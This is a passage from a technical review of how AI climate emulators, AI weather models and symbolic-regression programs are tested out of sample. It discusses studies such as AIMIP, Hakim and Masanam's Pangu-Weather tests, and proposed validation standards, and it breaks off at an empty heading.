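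One of their tests calculates the correct answer with arithmetic instead of rerunning the parent. Suppose a tester heats the lower atmosphere by h kelvin a day and cools the stratosphere by the same amount. The cooling cancels the heating of an equal mass of air, which leaves about 7,210 kilograms of heated air above each square metre. Heating that much air takes 84h watts. If the seas stay fixed and the atmosphere stays in balance, the surface must supply 84h watts less. Evaporation carries about 81% of the heat that passes from the surface to the air, and direct contact carries the rest. If that share stays the same, condensation must release 68h watts less, so daily rainfall must fall by between 2.27h and 2.60h millimetres, depending on how much of it is snow. For h = 0.1, the drop is about a quarter of a millimetre. The standard ACE failed this test and the new design passed.

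The test is especially useful for networks trained on reanalysis, which have no parent model to rerun. But it covers only the quick response of rainfall to heating, and the 81% figure has to be recalculated for each dataset.

The hybrid method has been tested more narrowly than ACE2S-SHiELD+. Mahesh and colleagues ran it for one month at a time with fixed sea temperatures, and calculated the heating as if the sky were clear. Clark and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it works in long simulations where the sea responds, and that it leaves out the quick changes in clouds. It is also much slower than the emulator alone. The radiation program runs twice per step and takes about 8 seconds each time, while ACE's own step takes 0.35 seconds. A version for graphics processors could narrow that gap.

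Mahesh and colleagues want developers to test emulators against a physics-based model before using reanalysis-trained emulators to simulate climate change. This test can expose a bad design, as it did here. If an emulator passes, its design can learn the right response from the physics-based model's data, but the same design trained on ERA5 may still learn a different response.

The hybrid method could itself give wrong results with such a copy. The ACE that Mahesh and colleagues used was trained on data with constant carbon dioxide, so its response to other variables could not contain any hidden effect of rising carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide is not constant in any reanalysis. When Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained a version of ACE2-SHiELD on the historical runs without carbon dioxide as an input, its stratosphere still cooled over the decades, though somewhat less than SHiELD's. The network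 must have predicted the cooling from the warming seas or the state of the air. If a radiation program then added carbon dioxide's cooling to this network's output, some of the cooling could be counted twice.

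## Testing climate emulators in conditions they never saw

An emulator trained on reanalysis has no parent model to rerun, so testers look for conditions where theory or a separate physics-based model gives an answer to compare with. Some of the earliest such tests were done on AI weather models, which are easier to check because they forecast days rather than decades ahead.

### Four textbook problems

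Pangu-Weather, a network trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, forecast the weather about as well as the best physics-based models. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested whether it had learned how air moves or only which weather map tends to follow which. They gave it four problems with well-known outcomes.

They first needed a steady atmosphere to disturb, so they took the average state for a season, x̄. The network N moves even this state slightly, to N(x̄), so they subtracted that movement at every step:

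next state = N(present state) − [N(x̄) − x̄].

An undisturbed atmosphere then stays exactly as it is, and anything that happens comes from the disturbance they add.

| Disturbance | What Pangu-Weather predicted |
|---|---|
| Steady heating of 0.1 K a day around Indonesia | Winds converged along the equator, and a chain of highs and lows spread towards the poles over 20 days |
| A trough (a dip in pressure) about 5.5 km up, east of Japan | A storm formed at the surface within two days, and smaller ones followed |
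| The same dip at that height only, with no matching wind | Air flowed towards the low, then turned to circle it within about six hours |
| A weak low in the tropical Atlantic | It grew into a hurricane if it began deeper than about 5 hPa |

All four results match the textbooks. Each local disturbance spread outwards at a plausible speed, although Hakim and Masanam had expected it to change the weather everywhere at once, because nothing in the training prevented that. They concluded that the network encodes realistic physics.

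The second and fourth tests are weaker. For these, Hakim and Masanam took the shape of the disturbance from ERA5, by working out how the other variables usually change with the pressure at one spot. The training data contained many similar lows, so a network that had only memorized how they develop could pass them.

The third test is harder to pass from memory, because a pressure dip outside the tropics normally has wind blowing around it. After one hour the wind was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours it had doubled in speed and turned clockwise, and after six it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure. The Earth's rotation causes this turning, and the timing is roughly right, since a Foucault pendulum at the same latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn. Pangu-Weather uses separately trained networks for steps of 1, 3 and 6 hours, so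 three networks produced consistent stages of one process. In another good test, the researchers removed all the water vapour from a growing hurricane, and it died out.

Hakim and Masanam compared these results with published studies and did not run a physics-based model on the same cases. They call the results "qualitatively, if not quantitatively" consistent with those studies, so a rule with the right form but the wrong strength could have passed this check. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) is more critical of Pangu-Weather, whose forecast of Hurricane Lee was too shallow and noisy. This raised doubts about whether the model represented the storm in a physically consistent way.

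### Continents on a planet without any

Ullrich and colleagues ran a standard test for physics-based models on SFNO, another AI weather model. The test starts with winds and temperatures that do not vary with longitude, on a planet with no mountains or continents. A wave should then grow. SFNO produced a wave and remained stable, but after five days the outlines of Earth's continents had appeared in the temperature, moisture and wind, although the starting state contained no information about where they were.

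Ullrich and colleagues expected the continents to appear in SFNO's output, since all the training data came from the real Earth. Their appearance is weak evidence that SFNO learned a lookalike, because the network has no input for removing the continents. It was still simulating the Earth, and a physics-based model with the real map would also have shown them. The test does show that SFNO cannot simulate a different planet, which rules out many of the standard test cases. Hakim and Masanam avoided the problem by disturbing the Earth's average climate.

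### Faster than sound

Ullrich and colleagues also proposed a test of cause and effect, in which the tester adds a large disturbance to a single grid cell and checks how far its effects reach after one time step. No effect should travel faster than sound, and a substance carried by the air should travel no faster than the wind. Physics-based models rarely need this test, because their numerical methods have these limits built in.

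The test is stricter for shorter time steps. Sound travels about 1,200 kilometres in an hour and 7,300 in six hours, and it can reach the far side of the Earth in about 16 hours, so a network with a 24-hour step can't fail the sound version. For a six-hour step, the wind version is much stricter, because even a 100-metre-per-second jet stream carries air only about 2,200 kilometres in that time.

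Full published runs of this test are hard to find, but Hakim and Masanam ran a similar experiment before Ullrich and colleagues proposed it. They put a pressure disturbance on the equator and saw signals move east and west at about 20 metres per second, as tropical gravity waves do, along with a weaker signal at the speed of sound. Their disturbance was much wider than one grid cell, which makes the arrival times less precise. The test would be most useful for networks like SFNO and ACE, which combine information from the whole globe at every step.

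*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) tested whether four AI weather models keep their variables consistent with one another. Partway through a 60-day forecast, each model received perfect values for one variable, such as wind or pressure. Because wind, pressure and temperature constrain one another, correcting one should improve the others. Two general-purpose models carried the correction over to the other variables sensibly, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed this mostly fails. The four models behaved very differently, so an overseer can infer little about another network from a good result for Pangu-Weather.

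### Forecasting yesterday

A physics-based model can't usefully run backwards. Friction and mixing wipe out small differences in the air, and a reversed simulation has to recreate them, so small errors grow rapidly. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026) trained networks on ERA5 to predict the previous day's weather. These networks stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the matching forecast networks.

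None of these networks showed the butterfly effect either. In a physics-based model, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, increasing by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the networks, small and large disturbances grew at the same steady rate.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this with the published Pangu-Weather networks. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network, run continuously, showed something like it but was skilful for only 2.0 days. It also takes 24 times as many steps and produces fine detail that ERA5 barely contains, so some of the growth in small initial differences may be accumulated error. Their experiments on a simple mathematical system with fast and slow parts support the explanation more clearly, because they could give those networks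 all the missing variables.

On this account, an AI weather model learns how small motions usually affect large ones without reproducing the errors that small motions cause. This helps it forecast, but it wrongly predicts the effect of a very small disturbance. As with the Keplerian orbit network, an overseer who chose by forecast error would pick the less physical model.

### Eight models and one set of seas

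*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups. Each model had to learn from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years were the test period. Every group submitted five runs of each model, plus runs with the seas 2 K and 4 K warmer everywhere.

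The organizers barred carbon dioxide as an input in the standard runs. Because its concentration rises steadily, a network can use it to learn when particular events happened. For example, 363 parts per million corresponds to 1997, when one of the strongest El Niños on record began. A network could learn to produce El Niño weather at that concentration without learning what causes El Niño.

Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs stops the network from using it as a clock but leaves its effects in the data. In the earlier S and C table, if the true law were y = S + C and someone deleted the C column, a network would learn y = 3S, where the coefficient on S includes C's effect. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that their models can still pick up the effects of greenhouse gases through the warming seas, whether or not the seas cause those effects.

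The models simulated the past well. Most had smaller errors in average climate than CM4, a physics-based model from a US government laboratory, and most also reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better. They had an advantage over CM4 because they were trained on ERA5, which was also the standard of comparison.

With warmer seas, the models disagreed widely. The table leaves out the coarser version of NeuralGCM, which shares its underlying atmosphere with NeuralGCM-HRD.

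| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Fairly accurate | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Fairly accurate | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Fairly accurate | General warming, with no extra over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |
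| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The three models that cooled the land were also the three that underestimated recent warming. With the six groups split evenly on both results, an exact match like this would happen by chance only one time in 20. Ten years of held-out data may therefore give a useful warning, at least when carbon dioxide is not an input. An earlier version of ACE2 that did receive carbon dioxide reproduced the past warming, and Henn and colleagues think ACE2.1 failed to do so because it lacked that input. The earlier version's success had apparently depended on carbon dioxide, so its accurate warming trend did not reveal that it responded wrongly to the seas. With or without carbon dioxide as an input, an accurate trend is not enough to show that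 a model responds correctly, since the two ArchesWeather models had one and still missed the extra warming over land.

Some of the land warming in DLESyM's good result may come from warmer inputs over land. Sea temperature has no value there, so each group had to fill the gap. DLESyM's developers interpolated between coasts, and in the warm-sea runs they raised the interpolated values too, although the network's design makes it less likely to rely on them. Three of the other groups filled the land with a constant that stayed the same when the seas warmed. The fill method can't explain all the differences between the models, because ArchesWeather and cBottle both used a constant and only cBottle cooled the land. Another caveat is that DLESyM's training data included the first year and a half of the test period.

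### Right rainfall, wrong radiation

Zhang and Merlis had earlier examined in more detail how three models behave when the seas are 2 K warmer. They used ten-year runs to compare ACE2, NeuralGCM and an earlier version of cBottle with AM4, the physics-based atmosphere model inside CM4.

| Response to warmer seas | cBottle | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | AM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme tropical rainfall, per kelvin | +4.5% | +3.1% | +3.8% | +4.6% |
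| Extra warming over land | Little or none | None, and some land cools | Yes | Yes |
| Extra warming high above the tropics | Weak | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| Net heat loss to space | Falls | Rises too little | No output | Rises |

Total rainfall increased by roughly 3% per kelvin, as in AM4. The models also made wet regions wetter and dry regions drier, as physics-based models do.

cBottle's radiation was badly wrong. A stable planet loses more heat to space as it warms, but cBottle reflected much less sunlight and emitted only a little more infrared, so the planet gained heat. If the seas had been free to respond, they would have warmed without limit. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of sea, cBottle's planet lost heat, as it should. Such patches resemble El Niño, which the training data include, while uniform warming resembles nothing in them.

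Rainfall probably transfers better because the conditions that produce it vary so much in today's weather. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each kelvin of warming, and a network can learn this from the differences between summer and winter or between the tropics and the poles. But Zhang and Merlis found that the total was right partly because errors cancelled. Heavy tropical rain now sets in once the air above a place holds about 50 millimetres of water. This threshold should rise in a warmer world, by about 10 millimetres in AM4. It rose too little in some of the networks, which makes total rainfall too high, but the heaviest rain also intensified too little in all of them, which lowers the total.

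Mahesh and colleagues suspected that ACE had learned a lookalike rule that links warm air with rain. That rule could also pass the rainfall test, because it predicts the right sign for the change in rainfall when the seas warm.

### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) tests an ocean emulator on the climate of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit gave the seasons a different strength and timing. Subel and Zanna trained the emulator on about 290 years of a pre-industrial simulation from CESM2, a physics-based model, then gave it the heat, wind and sunlight from CESM2's existing mid-Holocene simulation. They could then check the emulator's output against that simulation.

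The new conditions consist mostly of familiar values in new arrangements. In each region examined, at most 0.01% of mid-Holocene temperatures and salinities fell outside the pre-industrial range, compared with up to 0.7% in a run with doubled carbon dioxide.

The inputs contain part of the answer, because CESM2 calculated the heat entering the ocean from its own sea temperatures. To measure how much, Subel and Zanna built two simpler models. One is a linear formula that predicts the state of the water at each place from the heat and wind directly above it. The other is a network like the emulator, but it receives only the heat and wind, not the ocean's previous state. The table shows how well each model's change between the two climates correlates with CESM2's.

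| Change between the climates | Emulator | Linear formula | Network without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal range, upper 500 m of the Pacific | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Size of temperature fluctuations, upper 200 m | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Underwater pattern of strong El Niños | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.88 |
| Average temperature, tropical Pacific | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the emulator learned something about how the ocean evolves. The last two rows are not, because a network with no memory did about as well or better. Without this comparison, 0.89 would have looked like the emulator's best result.

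The emulator's changes were also too small, typically about two thirds of the right size in the Pacific. It missed the slow cooling of the deeper ocean, and between 200 and 1,000 metres its average response had almost no correlation with CESM2's (0.01).

Training for longer did not reliably help. Subel and Zanna saved copies of the network during training and found that a lower error on the usual test did not predict a better response to the new climate. They report results from an early copy because the later ones responded worse. A user without CESM2's response to compare against would not have known to stop training at that point.

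### Why good statistics can hide a wrong response

Suppose a quantity x drifts back to zero at a rate a while random kicks of strength σ disturb it:

dx = −ax dt + σ dW,

where dW is the random part. Over a long time, x varies around zero with a variance of σ²/2a. A system with a = 1 and σ² = 2 has a variance of 1, and so does a system with a = 2 and σ² = 4. A score based on the average and the spread would rate them as identical. But a constant push F moves the average by F/a, which is twice as far in the first system as in the second.

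*Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators* (Falasca, 2026) tested emulators on a system of one slow and two fast variables. A network trained on 10 million steps of all three reproduced both the normal statistics and the response to a push. The study then hid the fast variables, just as climate datasets omit small, fast motions. The best network still reproduced the normal range of the slow variable, but its response to a push faded too slowly. The hidden variables retain information about recent events that a model of the slow variable alone lacks. Averaging the data over ten steps before training considerably reduced this error.

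Falasca also compared two kinds of random noise in the network. The average response to a push looked the same with both, but only noise whose strength depended on the state captured the change in spread. A climate emulator with the same flaw could predict the right average warming but the wrong number of heat waves.

He recommends testing emulators with a brief push to one variable at a time. If R(τ) is the effect still left at time τ after a push of size one, the response to any small forcing f is

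∫ R(τ) f(t − τ) dτ, taken from 0 to t.

No one can test every possible forcing, but a tester who has measured R can predict the response to any small one. R also shows which variables affect which others. The formula covers only small forcings, and a uniform warming of 4 K may not be small enough. Researchers have begun to test ACE2 this way by warming one patch of sea at a time. Falasca cites a study by Van Loon and colleagues in which ACE2's radiation responded incorrectly, and another by Wu and colleagues with better results.

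### Storms stronger than any in the record

Statistics are also of little use for events too rare to appear in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied tropical cyclones stronger than any in a model's training data. According to Subel and Zanna's summary, this work found that AI models reproduce extremes within the range of their training data but fail to extrapolate to new ones.

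Two newer results look more favourable, but neither contradicts this. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models in operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. However, the test used real storms, most of which are no stronger than earlier ones.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly adjusted the starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona until the simulated storm turned west like Hurricane Sandy. They used a weather model that let them trace how each change affected the outcome. The simulated storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Many storms elsewhere have had lower pressures than Sandy, so this one is not necessarily outside the training data. A search for starting conditions that produce an extreme storm may find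 conditions where the model is wrong, and no observation can show whether it has, because the storm never happened.

### Does a physics core help?

NeuralGCM is a hybrid model in which a conventional solver computes the large-scale motion of the air and a network supplies the rest, including the effects of clouds. It came closest to AM4 in tests by Zhang and Merlis, who credit the solver with keeping wind and temperature consistent but note that differences in training could also be part of the reason.

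The solver did not prevent every mistake. With warmer seas, NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere, while AM4 barely did. NeuralGCM has no carbon dioxide input, so it may have learned to associate some of carbon dioxide's cooling with the warming seas, as in the table with the missing column. Its large-scale overturning circulation also differed substantially from AM4's.

NeuralGCM can be unstable too. Zhang and Merlis had to change the sea temperatures and the computer hardware to finish their runs. In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (2026), Pallotta, Duan and colleagues got ten stable runs from the original version after applying a correction. Of two later versions that handle rainfall, one completed three runs to the end of 2014 and the other completed none. Scores that cover only completed runs make an unstable model look better than it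 is.

ACE2, which has no physics core, often reproduced past regional trends better than NeuralGCM, which has one. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared trends for 1981 to 2014 in 37 runs of each model with those in ERA5 and a large set of physics-based runs. ACE2 matched the warming at different heights over the northern middle latitudes better than NeuralGCM or the physics-based models did. Only ACE2 captured the drying of southern South America, and none of the models captured the drying of the US Southwest. According to the paper's summary, they all missed the trend in extreme heat there as well, but according to its results, the physics-based models captured it.

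Most of those years were in ACE2's training data, and carbon dioxide was one of its inputs, so this is weak evidence about how it would handle a new climate. When Zhang and Merlis gave the same version of ACE2 warmer sea temperatures, it predicted cooling over some of the land.

A physics core therefore seems to help with warmer seas, but it may not be necessary. DLESyM has no physics core and also came close to CM4, though the doubt about its inputs over land applies here too. ACE2 began to reproduce the extra warming over land after it was trained on physics-based simulations of several climates. Someone would need to train a hybrid model and a pure neural network on the same data to measure how much the core helps.

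### When the reference may be wrong

Nobody has observed the Earth with every sea 4 K warmer, so AIMIP and the study by Zhang and Merlis both used a physics-based model as their reference. They used the same one, AM4, which makes their agreement about which models fail less independent than it looks. Ullrich and colleagues warn against assuming that an AI model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a physics-based one.

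Zhang and Merlis criticize ACE2 because, in response to uniform warming, it warms the air high above the tropics little more than the air near the surface. But Rucker and colleagues found that physics-based models overestimated the warming of this upper air between 1981 and 2014, while ACE2 and NeuralGCM were closer to ERA5. ERA5 still shows more warming in the upper air than near the surface, so ACE2's response to uniform warming is probably too weak. AM4's response may be too strong, in which case the gap between the two models is larger than ACE2's true error.

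A disagreement between an emulator and its reference model is stronger evidence against the emulator when other evidence supports the reference. Theory, physics-based models and observations all show the land warming more than the sea, so an emulator that shows the land cooling is almost certainly wrong. Physics-based models disagree with each other about clouds, so if an emulator reflects slightly more or less sunlight than AM4, either could be wrong.

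## Validation standards proposed in each field

Most of the researchers discussed so far chose their own tests and pass criteria. A shared standard would set both in advance and let users compare models from different groups. The proposed standards differ a good deal in which lookalikes they would catch.

### Scoring formulas by accuracy or by recovery

SRBench (2021) is still the usual benchmark for symbolic regression programs. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) propose a successor with 24 datasets instead of more than 200. They ran 25 programs on it, each 30 times per dataset. Half the datasets are ordinary regression problems, and the other half come from physics and astronomy, including Kepler's planets and Hubble's galaxies. The benchmark scores each formula on its length and its R² on a held-out quarter of the data. It sets no passing score, but a program can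 be dropped if nobody maintains its code and it never offers the best trade-off between accuracy and length on an ordinary dataset.

The Kepler dataset shows why accuracy can't certify a law. It lists six planets, and by Kepler's third law the period grows as a^1.5, where a is the distance from the sun. With both columns rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula that came closest to the law in accuracy and length was

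period = 1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78.

A formula for planetary periods that used tanh had an R² of 1.00. But tanh never exceeds 1, so the formula could not give any planet a period above 2.76 on the scale used. Undoing the scaling with modern figures for Mercury to Saturn puts that limit at about 37 years, and Neptune takes 165 years to orbit the Sun. In the physics half of the benchmark, only one program recovered any law, and it recovered only Leavitt's relation between the brightness and period of certain stars.

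In *ERBench*, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy on familiar data is a misleading guide to discovery, so they score programs on whether they recover the original formula. They published 10,000 formulas for practice and kept 1,000 secret. Users download data generated from the secret formulas, run a program on the data and submit its answers to a website for grading. Of the first five programs tested, PySR recovered 29% of the formulas, gplearn 5% and the other three essentially none.

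The website compares each answer with the true formula at 1,000 random points, with every input between −100 and 100, regardless of the range the training data covered. The grading therefore also tests answers out of sample, and the tanh formula would fail. However, an answer still passes if it differs from the true formula by a constant factor or a constant offset, a rule taken from SRBench. A law of gravity of k/r² + 5 would pass, even though it implies a pull that never falls to zero with distance.

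Martinek (2025), in *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking*, gives pairs of equal formulas that SymPy, the algebra software most benchmarks use to compare formulas, fails to match. He therefore lists accepted forms for each of the 120 SRSD problems. A new form can be added if it is algebraically equivalent to the original and at most 20% longer. With these lists, the measured recovery rate of PySR's search engine rose from 26.7% to 44.7%. Martinek also barred formulas more than 50% longer than the true one, which gives the program a hint about the answer's length and may account for some of the gain.

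His test stops the search and counts a success as soon as an accepted form appears anywhere among the program's best candidates. A scientist looking for an unknown law gets the same list with nothing to mark the right candidate. SciLaws-Bench showed that choosing the best candidate is a separate skill, which weaker models often lack.

### Expert trust and numerical stability

de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2025), in *SRBench++*, add an expert's judgement to the scores. The same group had tried this in a 2022 competition, described in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023). Programs had to predict the next day's COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations and deaths in New York State. An infectious-disease expert looked at each formula and rated her agreement with the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. The final score combined her rating with accuracy and simplicity.

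The expert's screen showed the other two scores and the name of the program, so her rating was not independent of those scores. She was also the only judge and a co-author of the paper. The organizers acknowledge that comparing many formulas was hard even for a specialist. An expert can reject an absurd formula but may not catch a plausible lookalike. For example, most physicists would give 2π√(L/g) a high trust score, although it only approximates a pendulum's period for small swings.

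The competition also included an out-of-sample test. Programs trained on a function's values for inputs from −15 to 15, then had to predict its values from 15 to 40. The true function was a smooth step with a ripple on top, and none of the programs' formulas included the ripple.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, propose a measure that needs neither an expert nor a known answer. Computers round every number they calculate, and some formulas magnify the rounding errors. For example, 10000x − 9999x equals x, but subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers loses about four digits of precision. If s_k is the factor by which the error has grown at step k of the calculation, then

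s_k² = 1 + Σ κ_i² s_i²,

where the sum runs over the inputs to that step and κ_i is the percentage change in its result for a 1% change in input i. The score is log₁₀ s_k at the worst step, with s_k² averaged over the data. It is roughly the number of digits lost.

Real physics formulas typically lose less than one digit, while PySR's formulas lose about two on average. To compare the score with human judgement, Yu and colleagues showed 108 people pairs of formulas with similar accuracy and length but scores at least 2 apart. People found the more stable formula more interpretable in 69.8% of 870 comparisons, but they were not asked which formula was true. Although the paper calls them experts, the participants were volunteers from science and engineering. Their agreement with one another was modest (a kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

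A stability test can pass an inexact formula and reject a correct one. The textbook pendulum formula is only approximate, but it passes easily, losing about 0.3 of a digit of precision. A pendulum's potential energy is correctly proportional to 1 − cos θ, but at 5° that expression loses about 2.6 digits because cos θ is so close to 1. This would exceed the cutoff of 2 that Yu and colleagues use to filter training formulas. Rewriting the expression as 2 sin²(θ/2) brings the loss below one digit, although the law is the same. The score is useful for removing numerically fragile formulas, but passing it is little evidence that a formula is correct.

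### A validity record for each quantity

An approximation can be accurate enough for one quantity but not for another. The textbook pendulum formula gives the period to within 0.5% for amplitudes up to about 16°. Predicting where the pendulum will be after 100 swings, to within 5% of a period, requires each period to be right to 0.05%, which lowers the limit to about 5°.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, build a standard around this point. For each model, the tester fills in a record:

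1. Name the reference model that supplies the correct answers, and the approximation under test.
2. List the quantities that the approximation is supposed to predict.
3. State the range of conditions and the stretch of time over which it should work.
4. Fix a way to measure the error in each quantity and the largest error allowed, before running any test.
5. Measure the errors and, where possible, also prove an upper limit on them.
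6. Change something whose effect is known, such as the units or the strength of a force, and check that the prediction changes correctly.

Their first example is a weight on a spring in thick oil, which obeys

εx″ + x′ + x = 0,

where ε is small if inertia hardly matters. The weight starts from rest at x = 1. Dropping the inertia term gives x = e^(−τ), where τ is time. With ε at 0.05, the error in position never exceeds 0.040, so it passes a tolerance of 0.05. The proven upper limit is 0.095, so the record lists the position as valid but not guaranteed. The velocity fails, because the approximation starts at a speed of 1 and the real weight starts from rest. Making ε smaller doesn't remove that error, though it does shorten the time it lasts.

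Nee and colleagues also tested small neural networks that predict the energy gap of two interacting electrons from two inputs. Doubling both inputs should double the gap. An ordinary network had a typical error of 0.14% within its training range and 52% when both inputs were much larger. A network with this scaling rule built in kept its error at 0.08%. The rule did not help when the ratio between the inputs left the training range. Both networks were then off by 9% to 10%, and almost no predictions met the tolerances for both the gap and its response to a changed input.

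The record can also include the number of measurements needed to tell two laws apart. If their predictions differ by Δ and each measurement has a random error of σ, this number grows as (σ/Δ)². In one of the paper's examples, eight measurements are enough at a well-chosen setting, while a poor setting requires 332,510. For the pendulum, the exact and textbook periods differ by 18% at 90° and by 0.048% at 5°, so an experimenter using the same stopwatch would need roughly 140,000 times as many swings at 5°.

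Nee and colleagues' proposal is the only one in this section that makes interventions a routine part of the test. It needs a reference model, so it suits emulators better than simulators trained on observations of nature. They tried it only on small textbook systems and did not test a long rollout. They also wrote 256 questions for language models but report no model's score. They name no outside examiner and share the code only on request, so the proposal is not a working standard.

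### Engineering standards and general checklists

One older engineering standard, V&V 20 from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, covers conventional simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. It separates verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which compares the results with an experiment and accounts for the uncertainty in both. Verification concerns the mechanism because the equations are written down. A learned simulator usually has no such equations, so only validation carries over. Validation tests accuracy under the conditions of the experiment, and the standard leaves other conditions to engineering judgement.

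In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim proposed two rules for papers on machine learning in fluid simulation. Authors should compare methods at equal accuracy or equal speed, and they should compare against an efficient conventional method. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional method, 60 used a weak comparison. These rules make speed comparisons fairer, but they don't test whether a network learned the right law.

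REFORMS, a checklist that Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024, covers every science that uses machine learning. Its 32 questions include whether test data leaked into training and where the findings should hold. The answers help a reader judge a study, but an author could answer every question honestly even if the model had learned a lookalike of the intended law.

### A menu of tests for climate emulators

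Ullrich and colleagues make five recommendations for machine-learning climate models:

- build on the tools and experience from decades of comparing physics-based models;
- assemble a set of simple, idealized tests;
- compare the new models with other kinds of climate model;
- agree on an evaluation framework that can grow;
- find a trusted independent party to run regular comparisons.

They also offer a menu of tests as a starting point.

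| Kind of test | Examples |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the record | Average climate, monsoons, El Niño, extremes, temperature trends since 1900 |
| Sanity checks | Total mass stays constant, no substance has a negative amount, air near the ground is never oversaturated |
| Emergent constraints | Per kelvin of warming, water vapour rises by about 7% and global rainfall by 1% to 2% |
| Idealized cases | A growing wave, steady tropical heating, a developing hurricane, a disturbance in one grid cell |

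The sanity checks are easy to run and worth doing, but they rule out little. Ullrich and colleagues point out that conserving mass and energy puts no useful limit on how much a planet warms when carbon dioxide rises.

The rule that rainfall rises 1% to 2% per kelvin applies to warming caused by carbon dioxide, which also directly reduces rain. When Zhang and Merlis warmed only the seas, rainfall rose by roughly 3% per kelvin in both the physics-based model and the networks. A tester who applied the 1% to 2% rule to that experiment would reject models that were behaving correctly.

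The menu of tests could also miss the fault in ACE2, a climate model that reproduced past warming but cooled some of the land when the seas warmed. The menu includes a run with the seas 4 K warmer, but only to measure how clouds respond. The ratio of land warming to sea warming would be useful to add.

Ullrich and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to show definitively that an AI model gets the right answer for the right reasons. They suggest checking whether its projections fall within the range of existing models. This check would catch large errors, but a network trained on the output of physics-based models could pass by copying those models, including any mistakes they share.

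### The menu in use

Researchers have begun to carry out parts of this plan. Pallotta and colleagues tested ACE2 and three versions of NeuralGCM with the PCMDI Metrics Package, software that climate scientists already use to score physics-based models. PCMDI is the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison, based at a US government laboratory. The tests cover average climate, monsoons, rainfall variability and large-scale pressure patterns. They mostly compare models with the historical record, so they test how well a model fits past climate more than whether it learned the right mechanism.

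Two referees asked for substantial changes. One pointed out that the paper gave no uncertainty for any score, and objected that the scores for pressure patterns partly measured a separate neural network, which had estimated the sea-level pressure. The other questioned the paper's description of its use of sea temperatures from a different source as "a modest test of generalization". The authors agreed that this phrase was too strong and now call it a test of sensitivity to changed inputs.

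AIMIP, the comparison of eight AI climate models, also aims to meet some of Ullrich's goals, according to Henn and colleagues. It has common experiments and a common output format, but no pass mark. In *Reviewer Comments on “AIMIP Phase 1”*, a referee recommends major revisions. The referee's main criticism is that agreement with ERA5 shows that a model is close to its training data, but doesn't by itself establish that the model is physically faithful. The referee suggests adding independent observations, error bars on the ten-year trends, and perhaps checks of conservation and long-term drift. The models also differ in so many ways that the results can't show which design choice caused which error.

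The AIMIP organizers included runs with warmer seas, which exposed the worst faults. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls good performance on the historical period "necessary but insufficient" for a credible climate model, and the AIMIP results support that.

### The proposals side by side

The table below lists the tests in each proposal. In the last column, "Partly" means that the examiner either hid the test data or was separate from the developers, but not both.

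| Proposal | Fit | Out-of-sample test | Interventions | Physical constraints | Access to weights | Independent examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldeia and colleagues | Yes | No, only held-out rows | No | No | No | No |
| de Franca and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Only through the expert | No | Partly |
| Kahlmeyer and colleagues | Secondary | Yes, through recovery | No | No | No | Partly |
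| Martinek | Yes, nearly exact | Through recovery | No | No | No | No |
| Yu and colleagues | No | No | No | Numerical stability only | No | No |
| Nee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ullrich and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | Models should be public | Recommended |
| Pallotta and colleagues | Yes | Changed inputs only | No | No | No | Partly |
| Henn and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Warmer seas | Few | No | No |

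None of these proposals requires inspecting a network's internals, although Ullrich and colleagues want developers to publish their trained models, which would make inspection possible. Such a requirement hardly matters for formulas, because they can be read directly.

### Training to the test

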